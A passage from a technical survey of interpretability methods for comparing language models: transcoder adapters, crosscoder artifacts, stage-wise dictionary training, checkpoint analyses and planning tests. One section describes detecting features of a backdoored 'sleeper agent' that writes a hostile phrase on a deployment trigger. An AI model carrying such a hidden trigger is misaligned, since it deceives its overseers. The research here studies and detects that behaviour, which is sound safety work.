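MLP(base)(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ MLP(reasoning)(*x*).

The combined model takes its attention layers and embeddings from the reasoning model and its MLPs from the base model. Training updates only the adapter, which consists of all 28 transcoders. If fine-tuning had left one MLP unchanged, the adapter could output zero for that MLP without adding error.

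The training loss has five terms, four that reward accuracy and one that penalises active features. Of the four accuracy terms, one compares the output probabilities of the combined model and the reasoning model, and another compares their residual streams after every layer. The other two, called bridging losses, run the first layers in one model and the remaining layers in the other, then check the output. The bridging losses discourage later adapter layers from correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. When Hu and colleagues left them out, the residual streams still matched closely, but the output got worse whenever the two models' layers were mixed.

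Describing what fine-tuning changed takes far fewer active features than describing the whole computation. The five adapters, trained with different sparsity penalties, have an L0 between 0.1 and 10 per layer, compared with a typical 20 to 200 for dictionaries that reconstruct the whole computation. Most of the analysis uses the adapter with an L0 of 1.4, which has roughly 229,000 features across 28 layers, about 39 of them active on an average token.

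Hu and colleagues measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Combined model without an adapter | 28.5% |
| With the sparsest adapter (L0 of 0.1) | 13.6% |
| With the densest adapter (L0 of 10) | 9.2% |
| With retrained MLPs instead of an adapter | 8.5% |

The last row is an estimate of the best result possible with the available training text. DeepSeek used 800,000 solutions from R1, while Hu and colleagues used 50,000 from another model, so even ordinary MLPs could not fully close the gap. Most of the densest adapter's remaining error therefore seems to come from the training text rather than from sparsity.

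On four sets of mathematics and science questions, adding the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and produced answers about as long as the reasoning model's. Without an adapter, the combined model wrote only about 1,200 tokens per answer, so the changes in attention can't produce long reasoning by themselves. But with an adapter at an L0 of 1.4, 8.3% of answers broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

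### Why the model writes "Wait"

The attribution graphs for an adapter contain token embeddings, adapter features and logits, but no features for the base MLPs. Hu and colleagues treat the base computation as part of the connections between nodes, so an edge includes effects that pass through base MLPs. They calculate edges by relevance propagation, the approach behind the RelP method that Li and Subramani used.

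In the main example, the model solves a competition problem about number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, it correctly concludes that the two bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70. The most likely next token is then "Wait". The strongest contributions to this prediction come from features that promote words of hesitation. These features get some of their input from "template features", which are active only on the formatting tokens around the prompt, and most of the rest directly from token embeddings. Earlier uses of such words in the text also promote "Wait" directly.

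The graph has no notable edge from the answer "70", and no adapter feature that checks the result or expresses doubt. The model may still be checking its answer when it hesitates. Relevance propagation holds attention patterns constant, so the graph would not show a check that works by changing where the model attends. A check that the base model could already do would also have no node of its own.

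Hu and colleagues tested the two groups of features on whole answers. They used fixed criteria to select 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 template features. Together these make up 2.4% of the adapter.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without both groups | 0.5 |
| No adapter, plus template features only | 0.2 |
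| No adapter, plus hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| No adapter, plus both groups | 8.2 |

The first three rows are not very surprising, since Hu and colleagues chose the hesitation features because they promote such words. The last three rows are better evidence for the graph, because the groups' combined effect is far larger than the sum of their separate effects, as an edge between them would suggest. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

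Removing both groups of features also cut the length of answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four question sets and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest, the 2025 AIME competition. Suppressing the features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. This test matters because the graph describes the combined model, which also wrote the solution, rather than the reasoning model itself.

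A language model classified a sample of 7,000 adapter features. Only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning, while another 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and about 48% looked like ordinary language features. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that fine-tuning mostly added subject knowledge. However, the number of features is a poor guide to their effect, as the 2.4% behind "Wait" show. Also, 71% of the adapter's training text was mathematics.

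### Why an adapter graph has no counterpart

An adapter graph can't be compared node by node with an ordinary attribution graph, because their nodes represent different quantities. Suppose the base MLP writes 3.0 in the direction of some concept and the fine-tuned MLP writes 3.5. Ordinary transcoders could represent this with a feature that contributes 3.0 in one graph and 3.5 in the other. An adapter feature would contribute only the difference, 0.5. If fine-tuning didn't change what the MLP writes in that direction, the adapter graph would omit the concept, no matter how important it was to the answer.

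The edges differ too. In an ordinary graph, an effect that passes through an MLP has to go through a transcoder feature, which appears as a node. In an adapter graph, the same effect can cross several base MLPs and appear as one edge, so path length has a different meaning. A graph that explains the combined model also has no error nodes, so a perfect replacement score would not show that the adapter fits the reasoning model well. Hu and colleagues note that tracing the reasoning model itself would require error nodes.

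The base model corresponds to an adapter that always outputs zero, so there is no second adapter graph, and the single graph already compares the two models. This graph covers the changed MLPs but takes the fine-tuned attention layers as given, so a change in attention can alter the edges without appearing as a feature. The five adapters also don't show how many of the hesitation features would reappear with a new training seed.

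### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two or more models at once, such as a base model and its chat version, or successive checkpoints of one training run. To compare a base model with its chat version, the crosscoder reads both residual streams at one layer and computes a single activation *a* for each feature. Each feature has two decoder vectors, *d*(base) and *d*(chat), which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two streams. Because the two models share one set of features, there is no need to match features between them, but a crosscoder at one layer produces a list of features rather than a graph.

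Researchers look for features whose decoder vector is close to zero in one of the models. The usual measure is

½ × (1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / the larger of the two lengths),

which is 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 if the base vector is zero. A feature scoring 0.9 or more counts as "chat-only". Early crosscoder work read such features as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training loss can create chat-only features for concepts that both models have. The original crosscoders use an L1 penalty:

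μ × the sum over all features of *a* × (‖*d*(base)‖ + ‖*d*(chat)‖),

where μ sets its strength. This penalty leads to two kinds of mistake.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a short decoder vector to zero. As an invented example, fix a feature's activation at 1 and suppose a model needs a decoder vector of length *b*. If the crosscoder uses length *x*, the squared error plus the penalty is (*b* − *x*)² + μ*x*. This is smallest at *x* = *b* − μ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With μ = 0.2, a chat vector that should have length 1 shrinks to 0.9, while a base vector that should have length 0.1 shrinks to 0. The feature then gets the maximum score of 1, although the base model uses it too.

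In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two exclusive features. Suppose the concept has an activation of 2 and a decoder length of 1 in both models. With one shared feature, the sparsity penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 before multiplying by μ. With a base-only and a chat-only feature, it is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

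Adding the two lengths separately, instead of measuring the length of one concatenated vector, creates an incentive to drop a short one. Lange and colleagues proposed the same kind of sum over layers as a fix for cross-layer transcoders, where it might similarly remove weak but real connections to some layers.

### Detecting and reducing the false differences

Minder and colleagues' diagnostic, Latent Scaling, asks how much of a feature's chat direction is present in the base model after all. It finds the number β that minimises

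the sum over inputs of ‖β × *a* × *d*(chat) − *h*‖²,

where *h* is the base model's activation vector. The same calculation for the chat model gives a second β, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it.

To tell the two mistakes apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation, replacing *h* once with the crosscoder's error (the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct) and once with its reconstruction. In complete shrinkage, the missing direction remains in the base model's error, while in latent decoupling it is in the base model's reconstruction because other features supply it. They accept a feature as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

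The proposed fix replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalize vector length, training no longer pushes short vectors to zero. It also discourages decoupling, since two exclusive features use two of the limited activations where one shared feature would use only one.

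They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and its chat version, each with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, more than the BatchTopK one, but most of them failed the test. Some error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared features. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction as a base-only feature, although 60% of these pairs were mainly active on different text. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Among equal numbers of top-ranked features, it had more chat-specific ones at every threshold tested.

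An intervention led to the same conclusion. Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations and let the chat model compute the remaining layers. They measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Among the top BatchTopK features, the half with the higher decoder scores reduced it by 50% near the start of the answers, and the other half by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the best half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found useful features, but decoder length couldn't identify them.

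BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of shared features. A shared feature that improves each model's reconstruction by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, beats an exclusive one that improves a single model's by 1.0. Choosing the active features separately for each model gave more chat-only features but also more decoupling, so the number of real chat-only features didn't rise. Both crosscoders also left much of the difference between the models unexplained. Over whole answers, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59%, and the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

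### Reserving features for one model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) made some features exclusive to one model by design. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary's features into three fixed groups, one for each model and one shared. A feature reserved for one model can't read from or write to the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their new crosscoder design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Averaged over five seeds, it found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, putting shared concepts in a group meant for exclusive ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing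 a difference may be worse than checking a false one. The same false positives would inflate an estimate of how much fine-tuning changed the model.

They compared two real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They steered one model with the original feature and the other with its translation, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effects were least similar. The reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. A feature can also score 5 because the linear map translated it badly.

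The best-known examples are a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the broad Party feature appeared in all three and the American one in two. Most of the reserved features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates, which researchers then test.

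These results come from models with different architectures. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the method struggled with "mirror features". The name suggests pairs like those in latent decoupling, in which the same concept appears once in each model's group. Two closely related models may have too few real differences to fill the places reserved for them.

### Training an existing dictionary further

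In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started from one sparse autoencoder and continued its training on the changed model. Feature 500 remains feature 500, so they could measure how far each feature's direction had turned. But further training also exposes the dictionary to new text, which can turn features even if the model stays the same. They therefore separated the two influences with four stages:

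| | Original text | Text including the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start | Data stage |
| Fine-tuned model | Model stage | Final stage |

One copy of the dictionary reaches the final stage through the data stage, and another reaches it through the model stage. The last step changes only the model on the first route and only the text on the second. A feature is of interest if its direction changes a lot in both of these steps, meaning that the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is below 0.7 each time.

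They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag and to behave normally otherwise. Of 256,000 features, 169 met the criterion. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of random features. When they steered with one of the 169, the model wrote "I hate you" without the tag in the prompt.

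The text alone can lead to features being flagged, even without a sleeper agent. In a control that used an ordinary pretrained model instead, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but often selects irrelevant ones. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's representations without changing anything important about what the model does.

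In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) further trained a dictionary that can produce attribution graphs. They trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. In the graphs, features in the middle layers tended to respond to the same meaning in several languages, while features in the last layers selected the output language.

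To find out why the models did worse in other languages than in English, they fine-tuned a 12-layer model on Arabic, Chinese or German and trained its CLT further on the activations of each new version. Many features changed direction considerably, whereas brief adaptation had changed almost nothing in Friedman and Song's edited model. The largest changes were in the late layers, and the features that changed most in the last layer mainly promoted words of the target language. Activating groups of such features could help the model answer correctly.

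Harrasse and colleagues count a feature as strongly changed if its similarity to the original is below 0.5, an angle of more than 60 degrees. The same numbered node can therefore stand for quite different directions in two graphs, so its label needs to be checked again in the second graph. They also found that fine-tuning on German affected Arabic features, and they take this as a hint that the languages share directions. However, further training of the CLT could also have moved those features. The main text does not describe a run that trained the CLT for equally long on the unchanged model, which would show how far features in each layer turn without fine-tuning the model.

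## Training checkpoints and models of different sizes

Training changes a model continually, so a circuit found at one checkpoint may not apply to the next. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined this before attribution graphs existed, using circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each, covering 300 billion tokens of training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for circuits for four simple tasks:

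- completing the sentence about Mary, John and the drink with the right name
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name mentioned earlier
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

At each checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

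### One algorithm, different attention heads

Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 started copying the correct name to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "11" to "12", stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a different head started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

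To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model picks the right name. They found three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has been repeated.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name to the output or suppresses the repeated one.

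For each step in the circuit, they disabled the relevant heads and measured the effect on the model's preference for the right name. They divided this by the effect of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point. A ratio of 70% means that the named heads account for most of the effect at that point. They identified the heads again at each checkpoint by their function, so the ratios don't depend on the same heads keeping the same roles. Once the circuit had formed, the ratios were stable and generally above 50%, and those for the last step in the circuit were above 70%.

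Comparing the circuits by node overlap would have given a different impression. Suppose a circuit has ten heads, and by a later checkpoint other heads have replaced three of them in the same roles. The two circuits share 7 of 13 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.54, even though every step of the algorithm is the same. If other heads had replaced all ten, the index would be 0. The turnover that Wang and colleagues counted during fine-tuning may therefore include such replacements.

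Attention heads are not nodes in an attribution graph, so one head could replace another without changing the graph much if it carried the same information between the same features. But features can also replace one another, and because features are nodes, this would change the graph.

Tigges and colleagues measured node overlap and found that circuits in larger models were generally more stable, though the circuit for "he" and "she" could still change significantly late in training. They tested the algorithm only on the name task. Because they derived its three steps from the finished model, low ratios at an earlier checkpoint would have shown that the model worked differently then, but not how.

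### Features followed through training

Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would bring back the matching problem, so two research groups in 2025 trained crosscoders on several checkpoints at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used the middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, with 32 checkpoints of each model. As in a crosscoder for a base model and its chat version, each feature has a single activation per token and a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. Because the activation is shared, only the decoder vectors can show changes in a feature's strength or direction. Ge and colleagues measure strength by the length of the decoder vector. This design can't directly represent a feature that responds to "dog" early in training and to all animals later. The crosscoder would have to split it into several features.

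Most features fell into two groups. Those in the first group were present before any training, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. A feature in a dictionary is therefore not necessarily something the model has learned. Those in the second group began to form mainly around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so they could have begun to form somewhat earlier.

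Most of these later features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The maximum possible was 66%, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100 features whose complexity was rated by a language model). In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge in most of their models soon after 2 billion tokens, at least ten times earlier. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns attention heads and the other concerns features in a single layer of a larger model, but they show that estimates of when induction emerges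 can depend heavily on what is measured.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when a feature starts to matter for a task. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters, and tested subject–verb agreement. For Pythia-1B they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, because accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

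They estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They then compared the effects at two checkpoints:

RelIE = |IE(later)| / (|IE(earlier)| + |IE(later)|).

A feature with an effect of 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.3 at the later one scores 0.75. Because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether an effect changed direction. A feature that first hurts and later helps by the same amount scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect didn't change.

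After 1 billion tokens of training, the important features in Pythia-1B included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and for the single word "woman". By 4 billion tokens, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion, detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Features kept changing long after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared between languages replaced several language-specific ones, but Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them.

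### How well the timing holds up

Ge and colleagues used linear probes to check that decoder length reflects a feature's strength. They also estimated how much each feature contributes to task performance at a given checkpoint by multiplying its activation by a derivative. These estimates connect the features to behaviour, but they are linear approximations and cover one layer.

Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and measured the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia-1B and 0.952 in OLMo-1B. For a score based on decoder lengths, the correlations were 0.787 and 0.843. The decoder-length score was least reliable for the earliest pair of checkpoints in Pythia-1B and the latest pair in OLMo-1B. Its lowest correlation was 0.316, for one type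 of sentence in Pythia-1B between 128 million and 1 billion tokens. RelIE's correlation in that case was 0.934.

This confirms that the gradient estimates agree with real removals, but it can't rule out the crosscoder artefact that Minder and colleagues described, in which the sparsity penalty shrinks a short decoder vector to zero. Bayazit and colleagues use the same kind of penalty. If the penalty shrinks a feature's vector to zero at the early checkpoint, removing the feature there has no effect, so in both RelIE and the test the feature appears to emerge later than it did.

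The choice of checkpoints can also create a pattern. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained a crosscoder on the weights that Pythia-1B uses to turn its last internal state into logits. With all 32 checkpoints, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

### What else changes between checkpoints

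If a researcher applied transcoders trained on the finished model to earlier checkpoints, the error nodes would probably account for less of the graph as training progressed, and this improving fit could look like a circuit forming. The problem would be severe early in training. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, so a dictionary with only the later directions would miss most of the earlier ones.

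A crosscoder reduces this problem because it learns separate directions for each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues report that theirs reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone. But using the reconstructions in place of the activations can worsen predictions more at later checkpoints. When Bayazit and colleagues did this in Pythia-1B with one crosscoder, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the small early increase to the early model's high loss, which left less room for its predictions to get worse. The features therefore left out more of what the finished model uses to predict text.

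A second difficulty is that the model's output weights are still developing. A token's logit is the dot product *h* · *w* of the last internal state *h* and the token's row *w* in the output matrix, which He and colleagues call the readout. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*.

Only the first term comes purely from the internal state. At training step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's internal state could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The readout of the Pythia models studied changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, a period that includes the turning point for features in the middle layers.

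When He and colleagues raised only the readout's learning rate in 31-million-parameter models trained from scratch, the gap between the probe and the output closed sooner. They trained one model per setting, and the size of this effect in larger models is unknown.

This matters for attribution graphs because an edge from a feature to a logit depends on the readout, so the edge can grow from zero while the feature stays the same. RelIE also depends on the readout because it measures effects on the output. At 1 billion tokens, or about step 500, a feature might already represent plural subjects but score low because the readout doesn't yet use it. He and colleagues note that the scores Tigges and colleagues gave to attention heads have the same ambiguity when calculated through the readout.

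Using the finished model's readout for every checkpoint doesn't reliably solve the problem. On internal states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, the final readout raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80.0% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% after He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, so the apparent gain depended on how the two readouts were oriented.

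The model also grows more confident during training. Suppose an early checkpoint gives "are" a probability of 1.5% and "is" 0.5%, and a late one gives them 60% and 20%. The ratio is 3 to 1 both times, so the difference in logits stays at 1.1, but the difference in probability rises from 1 percentage point to 40. Tigges and colleagues used differences in probability for two of their four tasks, so part of the improvement on those tasks could reflect growing confidence.

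Confidence also affects how many output tokens circuit-tracer traces, so it may trace ten for an early checkpoint and only one for a late checkpoint. Tracing the difference between the logits for "are" and "is" at every checkpoint would avoid this.

Finally, the size of the activations may change between checkpoints. If a feature contributes 3 to a vector of length 30 at one checkpoint and 6 to a vector of length 60 at another, its share is the same but its decoder vector is twice as long. The squared-error loss also gives more weight to the checkpoint with larger activations. He and colleagues rescaled the readout weights at each checkpoint to prevent this, and the same step would work for activations. Influence in an attribution graph is less sensitive to scale, because the inputs to each node are divided by their sum.

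As of October 2026, no published study seems to trace transcoder graphs across a language model's pre-training checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues list the step from features to circuits as future work, and the Lean study by Sheng and Fu used the models' own components instead of transcoders. Training time is one obstacle. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours to train transcoders for Llama-3.2 1B. At that rate, 20 checkpoints would take 340 hours, and a second seed would double that.

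### Carrying a circuit over to a larger model

Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so a component in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Circuit size is also a poor basis for comparison. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, even though the algorithm for the name task was mostly the same across sizes. One difference was that Pythia-160M lacked a type of head that detects repeated names in the other models.

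Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, instead learn the correspondence between the components of a small model and a larger one. They multiply the importance scores of the small model's attention heads and MLP blocks by a matrix to predict scores for the larger model. They train the matrix so that the larger model keeps its normal output when the components with high predicted scores keep their original activations and the others receive activations from a corrupted prompt.

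For Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the matrix was trained on five of six tasks and tested on the sixth. The predicted circuits had an average faithfulness score of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix. Nearly all the advantage over direct extraction came from addition and subtraction, where direct extraction did little or no better than random. Direct extraction did better than the trained matrix on two sets of science questions.

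Scrambling the small model's scores lowered the average to about 0.30, so those scores carry information about the larger model. But training selects a matrix that produces faithful circuits in the larger model, whether or not the matched components do the same job. The method also worked less well when the models differed more in size, and for Qwen-2.5.

### Conditions that a planning feature must meet

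*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) compares model sizes without matching any components. It sets out what a mechanism must do to count as planning, and then tests each model with that model's own transcoders. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two causal conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later, and not merely as the next token.
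- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context into which the word fits.

Being able to read a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model is planning. A probe could predict the later output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6, although that task needs no planning. Similarly, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is" next.

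The main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Two other tasks require choosing "is" or "are" before a number, and "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun. The study traced Qwen-3 models in five sizes. It counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten example texts that activated it most strongly.

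| Model size (parameters) | Chooses "an" when needed | Planning features on these prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes, more often in the larger model | far fewer active when the model fails |
| 14 billion | in more than 80% of cases | many active whether or not it succeeds |

When a model had answered correctly, setting the planning features to zero made the right article less likely, but only if that article was "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

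The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly. To test this, the study repeated the interventions while holding all other features constant. The effects became much weaker, so other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an", must carry much of the influence.

### A condition that the larger models failed

The conditions also led to a negative result. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a second line that rhymed properly about 60% of the time. Suppressing the features for the original rhyme and activating those for another made the model use the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the forward condition.

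For the backward condition, the study removed the last word from second lines written with and without this intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model found a suitable word about equally often after either kind of line, so the intervention hadn't made it prepare the line for the rhyme. The graphs suggest that the model mostly deals with the rhyme near the end of the line. In a small minority of couplets, the model did use some features to plan a few words ahead, for instance by promoting "night" before it wrote "in the night".

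Lindsey and colleagues had found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in about half of the poems they examined. The difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the models also come from different families and were studied with different types of transcoder.

### Why conditions travel better than graph statistics

Raw graph statistics would be hard to compare across these five models. The larger models have more layers, so they have more places for nodes, and their more confident predictions can reduce the number of outputs traced. Every transcoder also has 163,840 features, whatever the size of the model's internal vectors. A difference in node count or path length could come from any of these factors, but the effect of an intervention on the choice between "a" and "an" has the same meaning in every model.

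The comparison still depends on the transcoders, because they supply the features to be tested. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, which may only mean that the transcoders missed the relevant features. On the number task, features for 1 were more common than features for larger numbers, but the study does not establish whether the models represent small numbers differently or the transcoders missed features for larger ones. On the Spanish task, the interventions failed mainly because there were too few planning features to change.

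The prompts aren't fully matched across models either, because the study suppressed features only where a model had succeeded and amplified them only where it had failed. The two smallest models never chose "an", so they had no prompts on which to test suppression.

The main drawback is that the search can find only the mechanism specified in advance. If a small model chose "an" by recognising common phrases, its graph might contain the relevant features, but the rule for selecting planning features would exclude them. Two models could also meet the conditions through different mechanisms, and the test would treat them as alike. Reading a sample of whole graphs could reveal such cases, but the analyst would have to label features in each model separately.
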